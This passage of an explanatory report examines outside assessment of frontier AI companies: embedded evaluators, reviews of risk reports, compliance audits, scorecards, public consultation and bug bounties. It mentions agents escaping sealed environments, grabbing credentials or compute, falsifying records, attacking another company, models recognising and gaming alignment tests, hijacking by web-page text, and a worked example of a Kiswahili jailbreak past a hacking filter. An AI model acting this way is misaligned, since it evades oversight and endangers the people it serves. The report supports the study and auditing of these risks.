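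Limits on what agents can access still offer protection when monitoring fails. Evaluators can test these limits by instructing a capable model to try to escape its sealed environment, and by checking whether agents can obtain passwords, data or computing power that their tasks don't require. Anthropic has reported that it seals off only some of its internal agents, so an evaluator could ask what the others can reach. This work exposes a company's most sensitive infrastructure, and Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried it.

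Alignment is the hardest of the three to assess. Evaluators would test checkpoints during training, look for training tasks that reward cheating, and judge whether today's methods will still work on stronger models. They could also ask the company's researchers whether they expect their methods to hold up for three, six and twelve months, and whether replacements will be ready. Few outsiders have the necessary skill, and training methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets. A company can reveal less by showing evaluators only a random sample of the training tasks. Evaluators can run their tests alongside training, so the tests need not delay it.

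None of these areas covers a criminal who misuses the model the company sells, so the company in the hospital case would still need the outside tests. Charnock and colleagues regard the three areas as a minimum and also want assessments to cover the protection of model weights and compliance with any agreement to slow AI development. Companies can start on these two areas before finishing the first three.

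Evaluators can draw on systems, people and documents, and each source has drawbacks. Direct tests show how a safeguard works in practice, but they can set off false alarms or disrupt real work. Interviews bring out knowledge that nobody has written down, though staff may censor themselves or reveal secrets unrelated to the assessment. Documents let evaluators check the company's claims, but lawyers may have to review them first, and a court could later demand them.

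Charnock and colleagues recommend combining all three, so that evaluators can compare what a policy requires, what staff say they do and what the system does. They would give evaluators the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments or, where relevant, as senior alignment researchers. The company would grant further requests unless it had a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share with the evaluators.

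Equal access has limits. In the OpenAI case, it would probably have let the investigators search the infrastructure data themselves, but they still couldn't have questioned the main model, because OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from accessing it too.

### How long, when and on what terms

A company can choose how long an assessment lasts separately from what prompts it. For example, it could start assessments on a regular schedule but let their length vary.

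| Choice | Option | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Fixed | Both sides can plan staff and office space | Time may run out before evaluators pursue an unexpected finding |
| Length | Flexible | Evaluators stop when they have enough evidence | Harder to budget, and the two sides may disagree about when to stop |
| Length | Continuous | Evaluators see changes as they happen and can check repairs | Needs the most staff, and evaluators may grow too close to the company |
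| Timing | When the developer chooses | Easy to arrange, so useful for pilots | The developer can pick moments when it expects a good result |
| Timing | Regular | Readers can compare results over time | The developer can prepare, and the date may miss a major change |
| Timing | After a set event | Scarce evaluators go where the risk has changed | Relies on the developer to report the event, perhaps after the harm |
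| Timing | Unannounced | Evaluators see normal conditions | Hard to arrange vetting and access at short notice |

Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Where there are too few evaluators, they would accept flexible reviews on a regular schedule, with extra reviews after specified events, but only temporarily.

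There is a strong case for keeping evaluators on site continuously when systems change from week to week. OpenAI's agents went from posting their first messages on the main board to attacking another company in three days, and a quarterly review would probably have missed this. But on-site evaluators would have prevented the attack only if they had been watching the agents' tests and someone had listened to them. Permanent teams of six at each of five developers would also require 30 people, and METR, one organization in the field, has fewer than 50 staff.

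The company and the evaluator should agree on terms before work starts. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the contract cover security, independence and legal protection as well as access. Company laptops, activity logs and limits on taking notes off the premises protect secrets, but very strict rules could stop an evaluator from following up a surprising result. For independence, the paper proposes the usual conditions, such as disclosing conflicts of interest and not tying payment to the findings.

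In its contract with evaluators, the company would promise not to sue them for good-faith testing within the agreed scope. The contract would also preserve their right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. It has to state clearly which activities it covers, because vague limits could make evaluators afraid to test thoroughly or could protect conduct the company never agreed to. It also has to specify who controls the published report and who hears about serious findings.

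### Inspectors in banks and nuclear plants

Resident inspectors are normal in some other industries. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at each power plant, and that a federal bank regulator keeps examiners permanently inside American banks with more than $500 billion in assets. These industries have found ways to protect valuable secrets while outsiders work on site. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, the bank provides a lockable office and gives the inspectors read-only access to the relevant systems. Certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

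The comparison is good evidence that a company can host inspectors and stay in business. It is weaker evidence that embedded AI evaluators will have the same effect as inspectors, mainly because regulators enter by legal right. In American meat production, no animal may be slaughtered for food unless a federal inspector is present. METR's investigators were at OpenAI by invitation, and OpenAI could have carried on if they had left. An evaluator without legal powers depends on the company's own managers, or on public pressure, to get problems fixed.

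Inspectors in nuclear power and banking also work from detailed rules. A nuclear inspector can compare a pump with its technical specification, and a bank examiner can check whether a bank holds the capital the law requires. Nobody has set a comparable standard for what share of harmful actions an AI company's monitors must catch. Embedded evaluators can report that the monitors catch 68%, but they have no agreed basis for calling that a pass or a failure.

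AI companies also differ from power plants in speed and scale. A power plant runs for decades with much the same equipment, so two people can come to know it well. An AI company can start tens of thousands of agents in a day, and some of them may falsify the records an inspector relies on. Banking is a closer comparison, since traders can also quickly hide losses. Even so, an AI evaluator needs to work on site and use automated tools they have checked.

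### Trade secrets, legal exposure and staff time

Developers' most obvious worry is that secrets will leak. An evaluator on site may overhear a conversation about an unrelated project, and staff may say more over lunch than in a formal interview. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators desks away from unrelated teams, logging what they open, screening what they take out, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They argue that an evaluator under such restrictions may be less of a risk than an employee, who may be able to move straight to a rival.

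On-site work can also be safer than giving evaluators the same access remotely. Attackers often break into organisations with stolen login details, and they may target a remote evaluator whose login gives deep access to a model. A company can reduce this risk by limiting that access to its own machines in its own building.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. After the Capital One data breach, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its security consultant's report. An evaluator's notes on a failed safeguard could also end up in a lawsuit. The contract can require the evaluator to warn the company of any such demand, where the law allows, and to ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. But Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will have to bear much of this risk, since an assessment that could never reveal anything embarrassing would give little assurance.

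While assessments are voluntary, the risk also falls unfairly, because only developers that invite evaluators create a record of their faults. This is an argument for making assessments compulsory.

Staff time is the easiest concern to answer. Evaluators need vetting, laptops and someone to explain the systems, much as new employees do. The company can appoint one person to coordinate the work, and developers can share a standard contract. California already requires regular summaries of the risks from internal AI use, so companies can use some of the same evidence for both. OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Hosting one evaluator for three weeks would cost much less, though nobody can show that an earlier assessment would have prevented the attack.

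### What companies have promised and begun

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most specific pledge, promising an outside team "ongoing access", with desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk assessors. Sam Altman followed with a similar pledge for OpenAI, while Elon Musk and Satya Nadella offered only general support. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had earlier answered a detailed METR questionnaire about their internal use of AI, a much smaller step than hosting evaluators.

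Anthropic's pledge has led to an agreement with Accenture, and OpenAI's has led to agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six is to spend four months at OpenAI, or about 104 person-weeks, roughly 35 times what Rein had at Anthropic.

That is a much larger effort than either of the first two cases. But Apollo's assessment and Transluce's first, six-week assessment both have end dates, so they fall short of the continuous presence that Charnock and colleagues recommend. If Apollo's team had started on 16 November, the day OpenAI signed, it would finish in mid-March 2027. OpenAI would then have to extend the agreement, bring in another team or accept a gap.

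## Reviewing a developer's risk report and auditing its conduct

A review of a company's risk report checks whether its published case for safety is sound, and an audit of its conduct checks whether its staff did what the company committed to in its framework. Evaluators can spend months testing the company's systems without examining either question.

In the hospital case, a tester counts how many of the ten attack steps the model completes. A reviewer reads the risk report and asks whether that result, together with the safeguards, supports the company's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. An auditor asks whether staff ran the test in May, as the framework required, and who approved the release. The company can pass one check and fail another. If its staff ran every test on time but on a network far too easy to attack, the auditor would find no breach of the framework, but the reviewer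 would still reject the conclusion.

People often call all of this "auditing". Brundage and colleagues use the word broadly enough to include judging a company's practices against the best in the industry. Anyone told that a model "passed an audit" should therefore ask which questions the auditor tried to answer.

### Checking the argument in a risk report

A reviewer first breaks the report into claims. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), but it makes this step easier by numbering its main claims. For example, Anthropic claims that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is "very unlikely" in its models. It supports this with four narrower claims, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It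 rates the danger in each narrower claim only as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned, and has two tests that each miss a misaligned model half the time and never flag an aligned one. Passing one test lowers the chance to 5.3%, and passing both lowers it to 2.7% if the tests' errors are independent. If a misaligned model can pass both tests by recognising them, the second result adds no evidence.

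METR has published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, according to METR's *Updates*. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). A later one, the *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, describes METR's method. For each main claim, METR asks whether Anthropic has explained the evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supports the claim, and whether METR itself believes the claim. METR calls a fault "significant" if it creates real uncertainty without changing the main conclusion, and "critical" if it would make METR reject that conclusion.

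The table compares three of the reviews.

| Review | What METR saw | Where it agreed | Where it disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report, a draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Catastrophic risk is very low but not negligible | Evaluation awareness may have weakened the alignment tests |
| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Survey questions, an internal review, some monitoring results | Catastrophic risk is very low | Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this |
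| November 2026, automated research by Anthropic's models as of 15 July | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Catastrophic risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

In its May review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected the evidence for it. Anthropic's models had become too capable for most of its tests of automated research, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer was "unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance, so an employee who chose it could have believed the chance was 1% or 49%.

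Five of the 16 employees first chose a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five, then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold. But one participant had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. Anthropic didn't contact the people who gave reassuring answers, who may also have misunderstood the question, so the follow-up could only make the model look less capable.

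METR also found gaps in the reasoning. Anthropic treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other sciences. METR thought this was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it. Anthropic had also ruled out only full automation, but progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment while people chose the direction of research.

METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a scientific field. In its March review, METR (2026) similarly wrote that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. Reviewers can't use evidence from public use before a release, or for a model that a company uses only internally, so the report has to be much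 stronger in those cases.

The review took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. The review still got results. METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count, and published a second version of its review that accounted for this. It also recommended a larger, neutrally worded survey with an answer option for a chance below 1%.

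### What a reviewer can miss

A reviewer who sees only the report can find weak reasoning but is unlikely to find evidence that the company left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), which they called "relatively lightweight". For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, METR had access to extensive internal data, which allowed it to challenge Anthropic's judgment about a threshold. This disagreement was more specific than METR's complaint about the survey in May.

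Reviewers should also list the risks, models and evidence that a report omits. METR didn't review the February report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, so its agreement with the report doesn't cover them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi thought it odd that Anthropic still excluded cyberattacks from its core threats in August. This matters for the hospital case because a reviewer could approve every argument in such a report without reading anything about whether the model can break into a network.

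Redactions limit what readers can check. In its November assessment of how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust that METR chose the right one. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold a research method, but withholding it makes a second reviewer with the same access more valuable.

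Reporting standards can leave reviewers with fewer gaps to ask about. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one called STREAM in 2025, starting with tests of chemical and biological knowledge. It includes a template for developers to report what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decision. A reviewer can then quickly see if a company has left out its computing budget or its comparison with human experts, but the test may still be poor even if the report is complete.

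### When Anthropic must have an outside review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't require an outside review of every risk report. One of the conditions for a compulsory review is that a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and Anthropic itself judges whether that has happened. METR's disagreement in November was about a judgment of this kind. A company that wrongly places its model below the threshold could avoid the review that might have corrected the mistake. A rule that didn't depend on the company's assessment, such as a requirement for one full review a year, would close this gap.

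The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, may also request a review. According to thezvi, it didn't request one for the August report, and he urged it to do so next time. When Anthropic introduced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, it promised to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. METR's reviews are a start, though each covers only part of a report.

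### The four assurance levels

Reviewers mostly accept the developer's account of what it did, while auditors check it. Illinois will require a yearly compliance audit from 2028. The EU Code is less strict. Under Measure 8.1, a signatory must make someone, such as its head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or another independent body that its risk management is adequate. This person must provide internal assurance, but outside assurance only "as appropriate". Appendix 4.5, on security, includes outside security reviews and red-teaming, so a signatory could have outsiders test its defences against theft and leave the rest of its framework to its own auditors.

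In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The table shows how they apply to the filter that blocks requests for help with attacks on hospitals.

| Level | How the auditor works | What the auditor could claim about the filter | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and looks mainly at one system | It blocked the attacks the auditor tried, if the company described the setup accurately | Best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
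| AAL-2 | Sees more confidential material, relies less on the company's statements and looks at company-wide risks | Internal records support the company's claim that the filter covers all its customers | Near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Takes less for granted and examines the company's systems and processes more fully | The auditor has confirmed for itself that the filter, and the staff who act on its alarms, work across the company | Not yet feasible |
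| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception | The company couldn't have hidden a serious failure of the filter | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, the best outside assessments in early 2026 reached only the lowest level, and most fell below it because they relied on public information and products. Brundage and colleagues concluded that frontier AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Since then, METR has worked inside Anthropic and OpenAI and seen confidential data, as an AAL-2 auditor would need to. But each of these projects covered only a few questions, and METR wrote that its pilot assessment of several companies in early 2026 "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

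The proposed audits would cover the whole company, including its internal use of AI, its security and how it makes safety decisions. They would examine deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. This is much broader than checking compliance with a framework, and an auditor that can't cover it all should state which parts it examined.

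### Criteria and evidence

The auditor first turns the framework into statements that the evidence can prove or disprove. "Staff will run the copied-network test each time training compute doubles" is a good criterion, but "We will seek outside evaluation as appropriate" is too vague. The auditor can ask the company to define "appropriate" before the audit starts, or report that the promise can't be audited. The auditor also has to judge each decision against the version of the framework that applied that day.

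Criteria for adequacy are harder to find. Ziosi and colleagues point out that scientists have reached no stable consensus on many of these risks, and that some common practices at AI companies conflict with established risk management. An auditor who judges whether a safeguard is adequate therefore has to explain the standard it used. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to set their own measures instead of only confirming those the company chose.

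The auditor then gathers evidence. Records that a system creates automatically are best, followed by documents that staff write afterwards, and then a manager's assurance. The auditor also needs a complete list of the occasions when the framework required something. If the framework requires a test each time training compute doubles, for example, the auditor should find the date of each doubling in the computing records and look for the matching test. Starting from the company's file of completed tests would miss any that staff skipped.

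Auditors need to test some of a developer's promises directly. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and retroactively revised Anthropic's rating for one category of chemical and biological risk. A written policy might have shown the classifier in place the whole time. An auditor who sent harmless test requests through every route to the model each month would have had a good chance of finding such a gap early, if it affected one of those routes.

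### How many cases to sample

A large company makes too many decisions for an auditor to read them all. If a share *p* of the decisions breach the framework, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one breach is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p*, the share of cases that contain a breach, is 5%, the chance that 59 cases contain no breach is 0.95^59, or about 4.9%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. Rarer breaches require far larger samples.

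| Share of decisions that breach the framework | Chance that 59 cases include a breach | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 |

If an auditor samples 59 decisions and finds no breaches, that is good evidence, at the 95% confidence level, that fewer than 5% of all decisions breach the framework, but the company could still have many breaches. If it made 10,000 decisions and 1% of them breached the framework, there would be 100 breaches, and the auditor would have a 55% chance of seeing none. If the sample contains one breach, the true rate could be almost 8% at the same confidence level.

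The formula assumes that the auditor picks the cases at random, so it doesn't apply if the company picks them. It also assumes that the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor recognises only four in five, the chance of finding at least one at a 5% breach rate falls from 95% to 91%. The auditor can read fewer cases when the total is small, because each case is a larger share of it. If the company made only 200 decisions and ten were breaches, reading 51 cases would be enough for a 95% chance.

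Sampling is a poor way to find a single disastrous decision. If one of a year's 1,000 decisions was to release a model without the required safeguards, an auditor who sampled 59 of them would have about a 6% chance of finding it. The auditor should read every decision to release a model, raise a threshold or skip an outside test, and sample only the routine ones, such as requests to give an agent another tool.

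### Findings and remedies

An audit finding is much more useful to the board if it covers what the framework required, what happened, why it happened and how much it matters than if it just reads "partly compliant". In the hospital case, the auditor might write that staff missed two of nine required tests because the test servers were busy, and that the model completed three more attack steps in the test after the gap than in the test before it.

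Kalkar and colleagues would limit each finding to what the evaluator examined. The record would list the version of the system, its permitted uses, the tools connected to it, the safeguards in scope and anything the evaluator left out. A favourable finding about the model in a hospital's billing office wouldn't apply to the same model in its emergency department. Brundage and colleagues add that findings should expire automatically when an assumption behind them stops being true. For example, an auditor's conclusion about a company's filter should lapse the day the company replaces that filter.

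Before finishing its review, the auditor should let the company correct factual errors but not negotiate the conclusion. METR's review in May followed this pattern. METR shared its list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, but still advised readers to use the version of its review that judged the company's risk report as METR first received it.

For each breach, the company then names a person to fix the cause by a deadline. In the hospital case, running the two missed tests late would not be enough, because the servers would be busy again when the next tests were due. The company would have to reserve computing time for the tests or stop training until they were done. The auditor should later check the fix on new cases, since the company will already have corrected the old ones. If the company disputes a serious finding or misses the deadline, the matter should go to its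 board.

### What scorecards find

Outsiders without any access can still compare what companies publish, as SaferAI did in its study of twelve companies' safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies on 35 indicators in its AI Safety Index, using public documents and answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent catastrophe from much more capable AI.

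The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by academics at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but the researchers had changed the indicators and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that companies became more secretive. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest in 2025, with 14 each. IBM scored highest, with 95, but by late that year it had published only a summary of its existing practices, despite having promised a safety framework in Seoul. A high score for disclosure is therefore a poor guide to how well a company manages severe risks.

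Wang, Huang and colleagues came closer to a compliance audit in 2025, when they checked whether 16 companies had kept the voluntary promises they made to the White House two years earlier. On average, the companies earned just over half of the available points. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Companies have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so a zero may mean that a company's security is poor or only that it published nothing on the subject.

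Scorecards are cheap to produce and don't require the companies' consent. They are good at showing that a company has published no framework or has promised less than its competitors, but they can't show whether staff skipped the test in May or whether a filter was working. They may also penalise honesty if a company loses points for disclosing a failure while a competitor hides the same one. Someone choosing between two suppliers could use a scorecard to decide what to ask them, but would need an audit to check the answers.

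### The objection that audits reward paperwork

Critics of auditing argue that it teaches companies to produce good records instead of safe products. An auditor can confirm in minutes that a manager signed a form, but may need weeks to judge whether the test behind it was hard enough. The auditor and the company both save money by concentrating on the form. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI auditing could become a "checkbox exercise".

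Anthropic's staff survey shows how this could happen. An auditor with a checklist would have found that the company ran the survey, recorded the answers and followed up the unusual ones. METR asked whether the answers could support the company's conclusion, and so rejected the survey as evidence. An audit should therefore come with a review of the company's reasoning and direct tests of its most important safeguards. According to METR, for example, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks in October 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and found several new weaknesses. They couldn't have found these by checking that OpenAI had a monitoring policy.

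Brundage and colleagues also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, which would discourage careless work. But inspectors need standards to judge auditors against, and few exist for AI. Until there are more, inspectors might also resort to checking forms.

Records are still necessary, because without them nobody can establish a year later why the company released a model. To find out whether an auditor does more than collect records, a company's board could have someone add a few invented cases to the auditor's sample, each with complete paperwork but a test too weak to support the decision. If the auditor approved those cases, the board would know that the auditor had checked only the paperwork.

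## Consulting researchers, civil society and the public

Developers choose most of the evaluators, reviewers and auditors who examine their models under contract, and nearly all are specialists. Academics, civil society groups and members of the public can contribute without a contract by naming harms that a developer has overlooked, helping judge which risks are acceptable, testing released models and reporting faults.

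Suppose the company in the hospital case assumes that an attack on patient records would mainly cause delays. A nurse who has never tested an AI model could explain that the drug cabinets on her ward open only while the records system is running, so an attack would leave patients without medicine. The company would then have to raise its estimate of the attack's severity.

| Method | Most useful for | What it yields | What it costs | How it fails |
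|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Naming harms and estimating their likelihood | Informed judgments where data are scarce | Experts' time, often over several rounds | Members share the same blind spots |
| Community consultation | Naming harms and judging acceptability | Detailed knowledge of how a harm would affect people | Travel, translation, payment and weeks of staff time | Organised groups dominate, or the company has already decided |
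| Survey | Judging acceptability | Many people's views in a comparable form | Little per person | Answers depend on the wording and on what people have just heard |
| Public red-teaming | Testing released models | Many unexpected ways to break a model | Computing, supervision and sorting of results | Testers have too little time for difficult attacks |
| Bug bounty | Testing and reporting | Specific faults, with steps to reproduce them | Rewards, and staff to check claims | Testers look only for faults that pay |
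| Fault report | Reporting | Problems that arise in real use | Staff to sort and answer reports | People don't know where to report, or leave out key details |

### Asking experts and the public about harms

Under Measure 3.1 of the EU Code, a company must gather information about each risk from sources other than the model itself. Samwald and colleagues list eight kinds of method, from web searches to forecasts. One is expert interviews or panels, and another is participatory research into how models affect people, including vulnerable groups, through lay interviews, surveys, community consultations and other methods. The eight kinds are only examples, so a company can comply without consulting the public if its other research is thorough enough for the risk.

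The company must use what it learns to design its model evaluations. After hearing from the nurse, for instance, it could add the drug cabinets to its copied network. The company must also explain in its framework whether, and by what process, input from outsiders influences its decisions to develop, sell or use a model. As with the Seoul commitments, it may answer that such input has no influence.

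*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own, which limits the influence of loud or senior members. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 79% were from North America or Europe and two were from Africa. Agreement in such a group may partly reflect a shared background.

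*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) reports a survey of 960 people in the United States about how generative AI fails, what risks follow and who should deal with them. Participants named a wide range of societal risks across different uses, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a narrow set. The survey also found that people can be good at using AI but unaware of potentially harmful ways companies develop it. A developer could therefore learn more from such a survey about everyday use than about its own training practices.

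Neither study can be linked to a change in a developer's model or framework. A company that runs its own consultation can show its effect by consulting people before the test plan is final and recording its answer to each suggestion. It shouldn't treat attendance as approval. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government, but states that participants don't necessarily endorse its recommendations.

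### Who should decide which risks are acceptable

When Stelling and colleagues scored safety frameworks, they gave companies credit for asking the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable. At least one company scored zero on this criterion because the researchers found no evidence that it had asked either.

The argument for including lay people is that whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on values. Specialists can estimate how often a model would help someone attack a hospital, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger patients should accept in return for cheaper software. Patients also bear much of the risk of a release that the developer profits from.

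However, severe risks are hard to judge without training. Most people can't tell whether a model that helps with one step in making a pathogen has removed the hardest step, and some of the evidence is too dangerous to show them. Their views may also depend on whom they have just heard. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares the answers of 89 people before and after an event at Harvard. Their average estimate of the existential risk from AI rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to 60–80%.

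The audience chose to attend, so its high estimates are a poor guide to what the wider public thinks. The shift shows that a company could influence a consultation through its choice of speakers. But people are supposed to learn at a consultation, and changing their minds doesn't make their judgment bad. University students and staff didn't differ significantly from the rest of the audience, though with only 25 of them the poll could have missed a real difference.

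There is a strong case for relying on specialists to judge how likely and how severe a harm is, but a much weaker one for letting them decide how much of it to accept. Suppose specialists estimate that an AI model would raise the yearly chance of a deadly hospital attack in one country from 2% to 3%. A representative panel of the public could then discuss whether that is acceptable and what safeguards it would want first. The company would have to present the figures carefully, because "one percentage point higher" and "50% more likely" describe the same change but may lead the panel to different answers.

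A company could adapt the survey design in *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026). In June 2025, the researchers recruited people in Germany using quotas for age, gender and education, and gave them a fictional account of AI helping to resolve legal disputes. Respondents rated whether the benefits of two uses of AI outweighed the risks, then explained their reasoning in writing. These explanations can help separate people who reject a risk from people who misunderstood it. The survey took a median of 15 minutes, which is too short for a question about mass-casualty attacks. A panel considering such attacks would need several days and a chance to question specialists who disagree with one another.

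The public should help set the risk tolerance in the framework, and specialists should judge whether each model stays within it. A public vote on every release would require lay people to do the specialists' work. This division of work isn't perfect, since specialists also make value judgments when they choose a safety margin, and a panel in one country can't consent on behalf of people elsewhere.

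### Bug bounties and public red-teaming

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting faults. OpenAI has run one for security flaws since April 2023 and had rewarded 409 reports by March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*. That month it added a Safety Bug Bounty for dangerous behaviour that doesn't count as a security flaw. In November it raised its top reward to $172,000, as Pogorelec (2026) reported in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. It also plans a security sprint with outside researchers, according to Ticong's (2026) *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*.

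Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) describes what qualifies for OpenAI's safety bounty, such as text on a web page that hijacks an AI agent and makes it reveal a user's private data. The hijack must work at least half the time. This saves staff from investigating chance results, but it also excludes some dangerous faults. Text that hijacks one agent in ten would not qualify, yet if 1,000 agents read the page, it would hijack about 100 of them.

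The public programme also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. OpenAI sometimes runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers can apply to join. If the company in the hospital case copied these rules, someone who found a way past its hacking filter might earn nothing, even though the company's decision to release the model depended on that filter.

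ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that OpenAI pays bounties only for faults with clear steps to fix them, not for requests for general improvements. These bounties are therefore a poor way to find gradual harms, such as people becoming too dependent on a chatbot. The number of rewards also doesn't show how much OpenAI changed its models or safeguards as a result.

In public red-teaming, a company invites many people to attack a model, at an event or online. The main benefit is variety, because people with different languages and jobs try different things. If 2,000 people spend 20 minutes each, the company gets about 667 hours of testing, but nobody will have tried an attack that takes a day. So if few or no attacks succeed, the company can't treat that as evidence that its safeguards would stop a criminal who spends longer.

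### Free access under Measure 3.5

Measure 3.5 of the EU Code covers monitoring after a model goes on sale. (Appendix 3.5 covers the outside evaluations described earlier.) The measure lists methods that a company must consider but can choose among, including bug bounties, anonymous reporting channels, community-run evaluations and frequent talks with affected people.

Unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", the company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators adequate free access to the most capable version on the market, that version's reasoning traces, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The company must publish its criteria for assessing applications, which may be stricter for the version with the fewest safeguards.

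The measure doesn't define an adequate number or set a deadline for answering applications. The company may also choose how to provide access, such as through an API or on its own premises. If it offers free access only at an office in San Francisco, a researcher in Nairobi may be unable to afford the trip.

The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce risks from the model, and may not train on the test runs without their express permission. It also may not sue them, close their accounts or otherwise retaliate over their testing or publications, provided that they meet five conditions:

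- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without express permission.
- They don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what is necessary, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They don't intentionally use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety.
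- They don't use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Disclosure under an agreed policy and timeline doesn't count as a threat.
- They follow the company's published procedure for disclosing faults.

Under that procedure, the company can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It may do so for longer only if exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk.

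### One fault from application to publication

Suppose the company in the hospital case publishes its criteria on 18 January 2027, the day it releases its model. A computer scientist in Nairobi who studies hospital security applies a week later, describing her past work, her planned tests and how she will protect her access. On 15 February the company gives her free API access to both the version on sale and the version without safeguards.

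She writes 40 requests for help with hacking. The filter blocks all of them in English but lets 14 through in Kiswahili. She then gives the Kiswahili requests to the version without safeguards, and it carries out several attack steps, so the filter's weakness matters. She runs the attacks on her own test network so that no hospital is at risk.

On Monday 12 April she sends the company her prompts, the results, the model version and the dates of her tests. The company can delay publication until 24 May, 30 US business days later. By 10 May it has retrained the filter, but two requests still get through when she repeats the test. She publishes on 24 May but leaves out the wording of those two requests. The company can take her results into account in the Model Report it approves on 2 June, before its upgrade goes on sale.

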